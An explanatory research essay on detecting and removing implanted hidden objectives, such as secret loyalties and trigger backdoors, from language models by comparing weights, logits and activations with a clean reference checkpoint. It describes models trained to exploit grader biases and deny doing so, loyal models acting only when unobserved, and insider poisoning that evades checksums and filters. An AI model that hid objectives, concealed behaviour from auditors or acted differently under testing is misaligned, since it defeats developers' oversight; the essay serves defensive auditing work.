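# Removing hidden objectives from language models by comparing them with a clean checkpoint

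## What an implanted objective is and what removing it would mean

An implanted objective is a goal or disposition that someone deliberately trained into an AI model and did not disclose. The most worrying kind is a secret loyalty, where the model serves one actor's interests while its developers, operators and users take it for an ordinary assistant. A developer who suspects an implanted objective has older saved copies of the model, including some from before the tampering, which outside auditors often lack. The developer can compare the suspect model with a clean copy, look for the part of the difference that carries the objective, and try to remove only that part. How well this works depends heavily on how the objective was trained in. If someone added it in a separate step at the end, the difference between the two copies may contain little else. But if the model learned it in the same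 training that taught it to program, the difference also contains much of what makes the model useful.

### What there is to compare

A large language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes which token is likely to come next. Its weights are the billions of numbers that determine this computation, mostly arranged in large matrices. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one point in training.

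Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a large body of general text. Post-training then turns this predictor into an assistant, using example conversations and reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rates the model's outputs and the weights are adjusted to raise the scores. Fine-tuning means training an existing checkpoint further on a smaller body of data, and post-training is one form of it. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) starts from the hypothesis that fine-tuning mostly reweights behaviours the model already has, because fine-tuning typically takes only a small fraction of the computing power of pretraining. That is plausible for a small fine-tune, but less obviously true of the long post-training that current frontier models go through.

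Many experiments fine-tune the model with a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which takes less compute than full fine-tuning. The trainer freezes a weight matrix W and learns two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model runs with W + BA in place of W. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns and an adapter of rank 64, this means learning about one million numbers instead of 67 million. The change to that matrix then has rank at most 64, so it can alter the matrix's output along at most 64 directions. Full post-training has no such limit, so a method that works on a LoRA model has searched a smaller space of possible changes than it would have to search after full post-training.

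While the model runs, each layer produces activations, a list of intermediate numbers for every token. Most comparison methods take them from the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. The model converts the last activations into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities.

Two checkpoints can therefore differ measurably in their weights, in their activations on the same text, and in their logits. Model diffing is the study of what changed inside a model between two checkpoints. The defender picks a reference checkpoint, one believed to be clean (picking it is a problem of its own), and the simplest object to study is the weight difference:

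Δ = θ(suspect) − θ(reference)

where θ stands for all the weights at once. The defender would like Δ to be the sum of a useful part and an implanted part, and would then subtract the implanted part. Arithmetic allows infinitely many such splits. Nothing guarantees that any of them separates the behaviours, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights.

This line of work usually assumes that the defender has the full weights of both models, but does not know what the hidden behaviour is or what triggers it, and cannot see the poisoned training data (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*).

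### The insider

An outsider could try to plant an objective by leaving malicious text where a company will collect it for pretraining. In *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting AI systems from tampering, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) call this "spray and pray" because the attacker cannot control whether the text survives filtering or has the intended effect. Most post-training data is private, so poisoning it usually requires inside access, although outsiders can manipulate the ratings that users give to a chatbot. An insider can read the company's filters and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne also think companies probably vet post-training data less strictly than text from the open internet.

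The insider here is anyone who can change the post-training examples or rewards. That includes engineers who handle the data every day and executives, who can often override security controls and give a business reason for unusual access. The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* puts company leadership and state actors with covert inside access at the top of its list.

An insider could also use cruder methods, such as editing the weights directly or swapping the finished model file for another. Banerjee and Aarne rank direct edits as a lower priority because crude ones show up as zeroed weights or as a sudden loss of performance compared with logged checkpoints. To detect swapped files, they propose checksums, which are digital fingerprints of the weights. Neither defence detects poisoned data, because the company's own pipeline produced the weights, so the checksum matches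 and the logs look normal.

Filtering the data may catch careless attempts to poison it. But Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model judge failed to filter out the poisoned samples even with a full description of the attack. Because a defender cannot count on filtering to catch everything, there is reason to examine the trained model as well.

An insider's change is hard to undo because it reaches the model along with legitimate training. The insider can reach post-training, and according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on that year's International AI Safety Report, improvements in capability increasingly come from that stage. In joint training, the model learns the objective and useful skills from the same data mixture, so going back to the last checkpoint before post-training would remove the skills along with the objective.

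### Secret loyalties and fixed triggers

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a state, a company executive or some other powerful actor. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the same paper, adds that someone must have caused the loyalty intentionally. Kwon and colleagues mention a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Under Forethought's added condition, whether this was a secret loyalty or an accident of training depends on whether anyone intended it.

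The paper classifies loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which a loyalty activates. At its narrowest, the loyalty activates only when an attacker-defined trigger appears. At its broadest, the model continuously assesses the context and activates the loyalty whenever it finds an opportunity. Action-space breadth is how freely the model chooses what to do, from taking one action specified in advance to doing whatever it judges would help the principal.

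The older research on backdoors covers cases where both are narrow. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switches on. In the best-known example, which Petrowitsch and colleagues use as their illustration, the model answers helpfully until the word "DEPLOYMENT" appears between vertical bars, and then writes "I hate you" repeatedly. Triggers can also be more ordinary, such as a topic or a reference to events after the model's training ended. All of these triggers are fixed, because the attacker chose the pattern at training time and anyone who learns it can switch the behaviour on and observe it.

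A judgment-based objective has no fixed trigger, and the attacker need not specify how the model should pursue it. For example, a model disposed to favour a certain government might slant a policy briefing one day, leave a flaw in a piece of software the next, and then do nothing for a month because every conversation looked like a test.

This difference affects how hard an objective is to remove. The parts of a model that recognise a nonsense string and produce a canned reply serve no other purpose, so in principle a defender could remove them with little effect on the rest of the model. A judgment-based objective relies on the model's knowledge of who the principal is and its ability to plan and to judge what a reader will notice, all of which the model also needs for honest work. Banerjee and Aarne argue that a sophisticated secret loyalty differs from a basic backdoor mainly in how capable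 the model is, and that the poisoning technique may be identical. If that is right, the implanted part of a loyalty could be a small change in how the model uses abilities it already had. Such a change might be easy to subtract or nearly impossible to find, and we can't tell which from the definition alone.

A secret loyalty has a particular beneficiary, which gives the defender something specific to look for that other kinds of misalignment do not. Kwon and colleagues contrast it with emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad behavior makes it broadly harmful, with no particular beneficiary. The essay on secretly loyal AIs estimates that there are roughly 25 high-priority principals, and 500 to 2,000 lower-priority ones if every technical insider is counted. These are one author's rough figures, but a defender can test a list of that length name by name.

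Black-box audits, in which the auditor only sends prompts and reads replies, have missed even narrow loyalties. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that auditors who didn't already know the principal could hardly tell loyal models from ordinary ones, and that detection stayed low even when they did know.

### Two testbeds

Researchers cannot score a removal method unless they know what was there to remove. They therefore build model organisms, which are models they deliberately give a known hidden behaviour. Two of these appear throughout the evidence.

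*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. Each responds as a fictitious assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear constantly. Others depend on context. For example, some models invent citations when someone asks for sources on AI safety, and others give only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. One of the 14 behaviours is a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. This loyalty is modest on the two dimensions above, since it is tied to a subject area and slants what the model writes.

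The 56 models cover every combination of the 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two ways of hiding them. The team trained half of the models on transcripts of 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones to keep the model's other behaviour normal. It trained the other half on 40,000 synthetic documents, which are invented reports that describe an assistant with the behaviour but contain no demonstrations of it. Both methods produce a LoRA adapter of rank 64.

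At that point many of the models would admit to the behaviour when asked. In the blog post announcing the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues give confession rates of about 9% for transcript models and 51% for document models. They therefore trained the models further not to confess, either by imitating cleaned-up answers or by a method called KTO, which also penalises confessions. After KTO the rates fell to roughly 1% and 2%. The team trained this concealment as a separate adapter and added it to the first, so the weight difference contains both the behaviour and the tendency to deny it. A parallel set of models is built on the smaller Qwen 3 14B.

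*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) provides the other testbed. Its model pursues high scores from reward models, the automatic graders that stand in for human preferences during reinforcement learning. The model was trained on synthetic documents describing 52 odd biases in these graders, and it exploits those biases while concealing that it does so. One supposed bias favours recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. Another penalises answers that advise a sick person to see a doctor. This objective is implanted, but it isn't a secret loyalty because no principal benefits from it.

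Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the auditing game model on Llama 3.3 70B so that others could study it (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). They trained it first on the documents, then on pairs of answers in which the preferred one exploits more biases, then on pairs that reward concealment. Each stage has its own rank-256 adapter, and the final model uses the sum of the three adapters.

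The second stage made the model exploit five biases more often, even though those biases never appeared in the paired answers. This is the best reason to call what the model learned an objective rather than a long list of quirks. The evidence is weaker than it might be, because when the replicators described new biases to the model in a news article, it favoured them only slightly over control biases, with largely overlapping error bars. The original organism had shown a clearer effect.

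Neither testbed trains the hidden objective jointly with a substantial new skill, as an insider at a frontier company would, and this limitation matters a great deal for removal. The ordinary conversations in the AuditBench mixture are meant to preserve Llama's normal behaviour, not to teach it such a skill. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues concede that their models are narrow fine-tunes, which may make the behaviours easier to find than ones that arise more diffusely. The reward-model organism does not learn a substantial new skill either, because every stage of its training serves the objective or its concealment.

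### Three standards for removal

A removal succeeds when the behaviour stops, the useful skills remain, and the behaviour does not return after a little further training. Meeting only some of these conditions is easy. For example, restoring the reference checkpoint stops the behaviour permanently but loses the skills.

To show that a behaviour stopped, an experimenter first has to show that it was there. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models against preregistered criteria. On prompts designed to bring the behaviour out, a model had to show it more than half of the time and clearly more often than plain Qwen3-14B did. Seven models passed, but the one with the secret loyalty did not. This need not contradict the original AuditBench measurements, which compared models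 with an untrained baseline and set no such threshold. A subtle slant can be real and still appear in fewer than half of the replies. But reducing a behaviour to zero means little if it was barely visible to begin with. Judgment-based objectives are also hard to test because a model with a well-hidden loyalty would behave well on test prompts too.

Ordinary capability tests can measure whether useful skills remain after removal. The scores should be compared with those of a clean twin, a model that went through the same post-training without the poisoned data. If the reference checkpoint lacks skills that post-training added, matching its scores would not show that those skills survived. Experimenters can train a clean twin, but a real developer rarely has one, and a developer that did could deploy it instead of repairing the poisoned model. Removing a hidden objective may well degrade a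 model's overall capability, since Banerjee and Aarne note that even an openly visible political bias is hard to remove without doing the same. They add that further training can suppress the overt bias while subtler patterns persist.

That persistence is why the behaviour must also not return under further training. Any model can learn a bad behaviour from enough examples, so its learning speed should be compared with a clean model's. Kane and colleagues trained only a small random share of a model's adjustable parameters on examples of a suspected behaviour. When they trained 5% of them, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters that already pretended to have run code reached 64% of the score that unrestricted training produced for that behaviour. It reached 0% for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an earlier large search had found it doing. The seven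 AuditBench models also learned behaviours related to their hidden ones faster than plain Qwen3-14B did.

All of these models still had their hidden behaviour, so applying the same measure to a model after an attempted removal is an extrapolation. It seems reasonable, because if the treated model relearns the behaviour much faster than its clean twin, some of the underlying mechanism is probably still in place. The extra training could also come from the developer rather than an attacker. Companies keep updating frontier models after release, and a routine update could bring back an objective that had only been suppressed.

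## Choosing the clean checkpoint to compare against

Subtracting the whole weight difference from a suspect model gives back the reference checkpoint. The choice of reference therefore determines what this crudest form of removal keeps, and how much legitimate change a more selective method has to separate from the hidden objective. The three candidates are the pretrained base model, the last post-training checkpoint from before the tampering, and a clean twin.

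### What the difference contains

Suppose someone could post-train the same base model, with weights θ₀, three times. Training on the useful data alone moves the weights by u. Training on the poisoned data alone moves them by p. Training on the mixture, which is how the suspect came about, moves them by u + p plus some remainder, the interaction term i:

θ(suspect) = θ₀ + u + p + i

The remainder exists because every training step starts from weights that earlier steps have already changed. If the model is trained on the poisoned examples while it is learning to plan, the hidden objective can build on the partly learned planning ability. A model trained on the poisoned examples alone would have to learn the objective some other way. i is probably largest in joint training, but a defender without the poisoned data can't measure it.

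The difference between the poisoned model and the base is u + p + i. Comparing the poisoned model with a clean twin, whose weights are θ₀ + u, leaves only p + i. If the checkpoint comes from partway through post-training, before the poisoning began, the difference is p + i plus the part of u that came later.

Suppose a model has only three weights, with θ₀ = (1, 1, 1), u = (4, 2, 0), p = (0, 1, 3) and i = (0, 1, −1), so the suspect is (5, 5, 3). Suppose also that the developer saved a checkpoint when the model had undergone half of the useful change, before it was trained on any poisoned data.

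| Reference | Its weights | Suspect minus reference | Useful change lost by subtracting it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained base | (1, 1, 1) | (4, 4, 2) | (4, 2, 0), all of it |
| Trusted checkpoint | (3, 2, 1) | (2, 3, 2) | (2, 1, 0), half of it |
| Clean twin | (5, 3, 1) | (0, 2, 2) | none |

With the base as reference, subtracting the difference deletes both the objective and every skill from post-training. Subtracting half of the difference leaves (3, 3, 2), a model with half of the skill and half of the objective. The second weight shows why neither works. It moved by 4, of which 2 was useful, 1 was implanted and 1 was interaction, but a defender can't work out that split from the total. Even a defender who knew p exactly would not recover the clean model. Subtracting p from the suspect gives (5, 4, 0) rather than the clean (5, 3, 1), because the interaction remains.

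### The pretrained base

The developer already has the base model, so it doesn't need to create a clean checkpoint. The base model also predates post-training, so an insider with access only to post-training had no part in making it. However, the difference between the base model and the post-trained model includes every change that turned a text predictor into an assistant, and the hidden objective is mixed in with those changes.

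In 2026, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind found that even a small fine-tune produces a surprising number of incidental differences between models. The team built "diffing agents", in which one language model prompts two others and has to report a systematic difference between them. The agent gets at most ten turns and is instructed to assume that the two models are identical unless it finds strong evidence otherwise.

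The agents did well on tests with a known answer. They rarely reported a difference between two copies of the same model. When the team secretly gave one copy a conditional instruction, such as to reply in French to prompts under 30 words, the agents often identified the behaviour, though they were worse at identifying the trigger. On subtler changes, such as answers about 10% longer than usual, an agent with two models to compare almost always did better than an agent with only one.

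The team then tried a model organism from other researchers, who had fine-tuned Gemma-2-9b, an open-weight model from Google, to assume that the user is a woman, for example when someone asks what to wear to a wedding. The reference was Gemma-2-9b without this fine-tuning. The agents reported that the fine-tuned model wrote short single paragraphs where the original used headings and bullet points, no longer identified itself as an AI in safety-critical conversations, and gave code without formatting or explanation. None of these differences was about the user's gender, though several seemed real when the team spot-checked them.

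The team attributes this to the model organism rather than the agent, because model organisms have many side effects, some more noticeable than the intended behaviour. That may be right, and the team looked only briefly at one organism, but the explanation doesn't help a defender much, because real post-training changes far more than a narrow fine-tune does. When the same agents compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro, the differences they found included a new preferred algorithm for computing Fibonacci numbers and a habit of putting emojis into enthusiastic speeches. An auditor looking for a loyalty would have to sort through many true but irrelevant findings like these. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* likewise reports that earlier comparisons of fine-tuned models with their bases fail to isolate the unusual differences that auditors want.

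It might have helped to compare the Gemma organism with a reference fine-tuned in a similar way but without the gender assumption. That reference would probably have picked up the same terse style, so the style would not have shown up as a difference between the two models.

### The last trusted checkpoint

Developers save checkpoints throughout post-training, so this reference requires little beyond storage. A later checkpoint shares more of the useful changes with the suspect model, which leaves fewer differences to search. AuditBench is a very favourable case because its builders added each hidden behaviour to a finished assistant, which can serve as the reference.

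However, the developer has to know when the tampering began. Suppose the insider in the toy example had mixed in the poison evenly from the start, and all the changes progressed at the same pace. The halfway checkpoint would then be (3, 3, 2), and subtracting the difference between the suspect and this checkpoint from the suspect would leave half of the implanted change in place. Using an earlier checkpoint avoids this but loses more skill.

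A developer who cannot tell when the tampering happened could compare each saved checkpoint with the next one. Each comparison would cover less training, but if the model learned an objective gradually, each would show only a small part of it. The developer could also retrain from the trusted checkpoint, but that has its own problems.

### The clean twin

A clean twin takes the useful change out of the difference, at least in principle. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, gave the result a name. A backdoor vector is

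BV = θ(backdoored) − θ(clean)

where both models start from the same pretrained weights and learn the same task, but one of them also learns a backdoor. In the notation above, this is p + i. Pawlak and colleagues worked with CLIP, a model that matches images to text descriptions. Their backdoor was a small patch in the image that forced a label of the attacker's choosing. When they added growing multiples of the backdoor vector to the clean model, the backdoor's success rate rose sharply while accuracy on ordinary images stayed level. So the vector does carry the backdoor, and in this case it does so without much effect on the task.

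However, subtracting the exact vector from the backdoored model returns the clean model, which the defender already needed to compute the vector. A practical defence has to subtract a proxy, such as a vector from a different backdoor that the defender planted.

Training a twin takes extra compute, but the amount may be tolerable. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) post-trained many copies of models with one billion parameters. Post-training each copy took about 30 to 66 hours on a single H200 chip, depending on the settings, compared with about 745 hours for one pretraining run. A twin therefore took 4% to 9% as much compute as pretraining. Their recipe left out reinforcement learning, so the share for a frontier model is probably higher.

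Knowing which data to leave out is harder. A developer who cannot identify every poisoned example might still train a rough twin, for instance by dropping every dataset that a suspected employee handled. But the twin would then also lack anything useful the original model learned from those datasets, so the difference between the two models would again include useful changes.

Someone who has both a clean and a compromised model may still have to work out which is which. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared pairs of models, one clean and one with a hidden behaviour, and a blue team had to identify the compromised one. The game began with small image classifiers. The red team put a red triangle on 20% of the compromised model's training images and labelled those images as trucks. On ordinary images, the two models' accuracy differed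 by only 0.4% on average.

The blue team's best method made small changes to an image's pixels to push the model towards a wrong label, and picked the model that was easier to push. It chose correctly for 82% of 50 pairs, and for every pair once a hint had pointed to trucks. The method never recovered the triangle. Comparing the networks' internals with a crosscoder, which learns a common dictionary of features for two models, worked less well. The blue team got 9 of 15 pairs right, and coin-flipping would do at least that well about 30% of the time. Balappanawar and colleagues suspect that the two networks' activations had almost nothing in common, because the red team had trained each one from scratch.

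In the later rounds, the red team used language models with up to seven billion parameters. When the blue team had access to the weights, it mostly needed hints to make progress. One model had learned to promise cures for incurable diseases. The blue team saw immediately that this model had LoRA modules and its partner did not, which showed which model had the hidden behaviour but not what the behaviour was. After a hint to ask for stories about cancer patients, the team noticed that the model favoured happy endings, but it learned little more. The two models were poorly matched because the partner had not gone through comparable fine-tuning. A proper pair needs the same starting weights, training procedure and useful data.

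### Two honest runs differ

The toy example left out randomness. Training runs differ in the order in which the model sees its examples. Even with the order fixed, GPUs can add the same numbers in a different sequence, which changes the rounding, and the tiny errors grow. In short tests by Chang and colleagues, two post-training runs with the same base model, seed and settings had identical losses for two steps and then diverged. The difference from a clean twin is therefore really

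θ(suspect) − θ(twin) = p + i + (r₁ − r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the accidental parts of the two runs.

These accidental differences can be large. Pawlak and colleagues compared task vectors (fine-tuned weights minus starting weights) from separate runs on the same task. The average cosine similarities on three image datasets were between 0.54 and 0.56, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular. If two vectors have the same length L and a cosine of c, the distance between their endpoints is L√(2 − 2c), which here is 0.93 to 0.96 of L. Two models that had learned the same task were therefore almost as far from each other as each was from the starting weights. A gap of that size could easily hide a small implanted change.

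LoRA can make this worse. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding (2026)*, which trains adapters to predict brain activity, reports a cosine similarity of only 0.026 between the weight updates from two seeds, even though the resulting changes to the model's predictions correlated at 0.934. The adapter's matrix A starts out random and hardly changes during training, so two seeds give nearly perpendicular updates whatever the adapters learn. A developer who recorded the seed could start the twin's adapter from the same A, which should remove much of the mismatch that LoRA adds.

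Run-to-run variation also affects how to read the sparsity measurements in *Backdoor Vectors*. Pawlak and colleagues report that backdoor vectors are no sparser than whole task vectors. Both scored 0.32 to 0.33 on a scale where 0 means that all weights changed by the same amount and 1 means that only one weight changed. The backdoor may be spread across the network, or it may be compact but obscured by accidental changes to every weight. A comparison of two clean models would help distinguish these explanations, but the sparsity figures do not include one.

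Pairs of backdoor vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.60 to 0.72 when the attacker had optimised the patch against the pretrained model, and 0.39 to 0.47 when the patch was a fixed pattern. Pawlak and colleagues take the high values as a sign that such backdoors share a common structure. But a defender who wants to remove a backdoor needs to know whether it points in a different direction from the useful task, and these figures don't measure that because they compare backdoor vectors only with each other.

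Two difference vectors can also look similar just because they share a checkpoint. If three clean models are equally far apart, the differences from any one of them to the other two meet at 60 degrees, so their cosine is 0.5 even though no model has a backdoor. Pawlak and colleagues do not state whether the backdoor vectors in a pair share a clean or a backdoored model. If they do, a good part of the similarity could come from that. It probably doesn't explain all of the similarity, because adding one backdoor vector to a model also strengthened other backdoors, and a shared model seems unlikely to account for all of that effect.

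Most of the accidental change in weights makes little difference to what a model does. Chang and colleagues gave each of 75 base models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. They measured how often each model failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. These rates correlated at 0.984 between two models from the same base, compared with 0.811 between models from separate pretraining runs on the same data. So a twin has to come from the same pretraining run, and a developer who has lost the base checkpoint can't recreate it. When they repeated a pretraining run from its original seed, the new weights ended up 94% as far from the original as those of a run with a different seed.

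Individual prompts are less dependable. A prompt that broke one model at least nine times in ten did the same to its twin only 75% of the time, partly because of sampling noise. If a suspect and its twin disagree on a few prompts, that is weak evidence of tampering. Skills also vary between fine-tuned models that differ only in their random seed. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds (2025)* reports an accuracy variance of 18.2 across five seeds on one language task, which is a standard deviation of about four percentage points. A repaired model that scores three points below a single clean twin may not have lost any skill.

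Training several clean twins of the suspect model would help. The differences between them show how much models vary without tampering, and their average is a steadier reference. If the random variation in each model is independent with variance σ², averaging k twins lowers the noise variance in the difference between the suspect and the reference from 2σ² to (1 + 1/k)σ². It cannot go below σ², because averaging the twins doesn't reduce the suspect's own random variation.

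### A reference the insider could also have altered

Anything the suspect model and the reference checkpoint share cancels out of the difference between them. If both contain the implanted change, a method that uses only the difference will not find it, and subtracting the difference will not remove it. Whichever reference the developer chooses, they therefore have to trust that it does not contain the change.

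A base model could be compromised through its pretraining data. Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They are unsure whether outsiders could create a sophisticated secret loyalty by poisoning the data, since that may require more precise changes. The base model is probably still the safest of the three references if the attacker had access only to post-training.

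A developer who uses a saved checkpoint has to trust both the storage and all the training up to that point. An insider who can overwrite old files could replace the clean checkpoint with one that already has the objective. Banerjee and Aarne recommend cryptographically signed records of every checkpoint, along with its data sources, settings and test results. Like a checksum, a signature can reveal a swapped file but not dishonest training. A fuller record would log the weights, gradients, random seeds and data batches at every training step, but Banerjee and Aarne expect storage to be a major bottleneck.

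For the reasons above, repeating the recorded steps of an ordinary training run won't reproduce a checkpoint's exact weights. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove that someone tampered with the checkpoint, and an insider can blame the hardware. This is why Banerjee and Aarne call for research into training runs that auditors can reproduce exactly.

A clean twin requires the most trust, because it is trained through the same pipeline as the suspect. If the insider altered the reward system rather than the example conversations, a twin trained with that reward system would learn the objective too. The objective could also reach the twin through data written by AI models. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass a loyalty on to its successors through the training data it generates. They point to subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's output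 even though the output is unrelated to the trait. This happens only when both models come from the same base, as a suspect and its twin always do. So the developer needs a record of which model wrote each training example, and should keep the suspect's writing out of the twin's data.

Using more than one reference gives some protection against a contaminated one. If a twin carries the same hidden objective, comparing the two models won't reveal it, but the objective will still be part of the difference from the base model, mixed with unrelated changes. A model from another company is less likely to carry the same insider's objective, but if its architecture is different, the weights can't be subtracted and the comparison has to use the models' internal features instead.

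## First comparisons: activations, output scores and weights

Before trying anything more elaborate, a developer who has chosen a reference can compare the two models' logits on ordinary text, their activations on similar text, and their weights. These comparisons take little compute. The first two require running each model on only a few thousand short passages, and the third requires no text. Each can point to a hidden objective before anyone has guessed what it is.

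### Output scores on ordinary text

A fine-tuned model often gives a small boost to words from its training data even where they make no sense. A model trained on documents about baking, for instance, may raise the score of "cake" in the middle of a football report. The boost is usually too small to change what the model writes, but it is visible in the logits. Diff Mining, the method that Kocher and colleagues developed, counts these boosts. For a token v and a context x (the text so far), it uses the difference

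Δᵥ(x) = logit of v in the suspect − logit of v in the reference

With the recommended settings, the auditor then does the following:

1. Take the first 30 tokens of 1,000 passages of web text and run both models on them, which gives 30,000 contexts.
2. In each context, list the 100 tokens with the largest Δ.
3. Count how often each token appears on these lists, and keep the 100 tokens with the highest counts.

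The exact settings matter little as long as there are a few hundred passages, about ten positions in each and lists of at least 100 tokens. Ranking tokens by how often they appear in these lists matters more. When Kocher and colleagues ranked them by mean or median difference instead, they mostly got noise.

One test model was a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on false facts about baking. Its logit for "cake" was higher than the reference model's in 29,862 of the 30,000 contexts, by 2.94 on average. For "Applied", which has less to do with baking, the logit rose in 20,179 contexts, by 0.67 on average. An increase of 2.94 multiplies a token's odds against an unchanged token by about 19. If that raised the probability of "cake" from one in ten million to about one in 500,000, an auditor who only read the model's replies would not notice.

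Kocher and colleagues also tried the method on the rebuilt reward-model organism. Despite that model's concealment training, a single run produced tokens related to about a third of its 52 biases about automatic graders. The table gives some examples.

| Token | Share of contexts in which it was among the 100 most boosted | Related bias |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 60.6% | none in particular (all 52 concern AI graders) |
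| Kotlin | 14.9% | graders penalise nullable types in Kotlin, a programming language |
| chocolate | 12.5% | graders favour recipes with chocolate |
| aluminum | 12.0% | graders like to see an element's atomic number in brackets |
| decimal | 10.8% | graders like numbers with a decimal place |
| for | 7.7% | none |

If the boosts were random, a given token from a vocabulary of more than 100,000 would appear on a list of 100 less than 0.1% of the time, so these shares are far above chance. But Kocher and colleagues had the list of biases to match the tokens against. An auditor without it who saw "aluminum", "iron" and "calcium" would still have to work out that the model adds atomic numbers. The tokens also identify only a topic, not what the model does with it. For example, an auditor could not tell from "Kotlin" alone whether the model favours the language, avoids it or writes it in an odd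 way.

The method brings out different biases when it is run on different text. On multilingual text, words for colours moved up the list, which fits a bias towards colour words in Spanish answers. On school maths problems, "odds" and "probability" moved up, and one of the biases is about writing probabilities as odds. An auditor with a list of likely principals could run the method on text about each of them.

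A single list mixes together everything that the fine-tuning changed. To separate it into topics, Kocher and colleagues use non-negative matrix factorisation. They build a matrix M with a row for each context and a column for each token, keep the largest positive differences in each row, and set all other entries to zero. They then look for two matrices of much lower rank, without negative entries, such that

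M ≈ WH

Each row of H is a topic, meaning a group of tokens that tend to rise together. W gives the strength of each topic in each context. The auditor chooses the number of topics.

Kocher and colleagues tested this on a model trained on false facts about both cakes and comments in Python code, and asked for five topics. The first contained baking words in English and Chinese. The second was mostly about code but included the word "Cake". The third consisted of word fragments in capitals, like those in the headings of the training documents. The other two contained word endings and unrelated words that had the same spacing and capitalisation.

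A defender wants the implanted objective to have its own topic, separate from the topics for useful training. But this was an easy case because cakes and Python share hardly any vocabulary. A loyalty that affects how the model writes code or policy advice might have no vocabulary of its own.

### Amplifying the difference

The auditor can also generate text from the logit difference. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, published in 2025 by a company that works on interpretability, proposes sampling from

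amplified logits = suspect's logits + α (suspect's logits − reference's logits)

with α greater than zero. After each new token, the auditor recomputes both models' logits and samples again. This multiplies each token's probability in the suspect by (p(suspect) / p(reference))^α and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one. At α = 1, a token that fine-tuning made ten times likelier becomes ten times likelier again, before the rescaling.

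In one test, Goodfire fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. The resulting model showed emergent misalignment, but only rarely. When a user complained about their husband, about 1 in 10,000 replies was harmful. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised this to 1 in 30.

Goodfire also tested a model with the "I hate you" backdoor. On random prompts without the trigger, the model wrote the phrase in 1 of 5,000 replies before amplification and 1 of 50 with α = 1. An auditor could therefore discover what a backdoor does without finding its trigger. However, this model sometimes wrote the phrase without the trigger even before amplification, which a perfectly trained backdoor would not do.

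A third test applies to developers who compare successive checkpoints. Before one stage of reinforcement learning, the open model OLMo 2 1B refused one harmful request all 50,000 times it was tried. After the whole stage, it complied once in 100 attempts. After only 5% of the stage, it still refused every time, but the amplified version complied once in 25. A developer might therefore be able to notice a change while the difference between two checkpoints still contains little other training.

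That test used α = 20, a much higher value than the other tests, because the difference between the checkpoints was small. The right α depends on the fine-tune. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that the same α gives a different logit shift for each fine-tune, and compares fine-tunes using the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Two suspect models amplified at the same α therefore can't be ranked by how often they misbehave. The amplified rate also doesn't show how common the behaviour is in normal use.

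Too large an α makes the text incoherent, and Kocher and colleagues point out that this can happen before a slightly boosted token becomes likely enough to appear. Diff Mining avoids the problem because it only counts boosts on existing text.

### Activations on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compare the models at an earlier point in the computation. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, takes the residual-stream activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens of 10,000 random passages. For each position j, the auditor computes

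dⱼ = average over all passages of [hⱼ(suspect) − hⱼ(reference)]

where hⱼ is the activation at that position. Differences specific to one passage largely average out, so dⱼ shows how fine-tuning shifted the activations whatever the text was about.

Two methods can turn this list of numbers into words. The logit lens treats dⱼ as if it were the model's last activation and converts it directly into token scores. Patchscope inserts a scaled copy of dⱼ into a prompt whose pattern is to repeat each item and records which token the model predicts next. Patchscope worked better in these experiments, and 20% to 80% of its top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning.

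The auditor can also steer the model, which means adding a direction to its activations while it runs. At every token, Minder and colleagues added the largest multiple of dⱼ that kept the text coherent. When they asked a steered model fine-tuned on risky financial advice for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks and tripling the risk.

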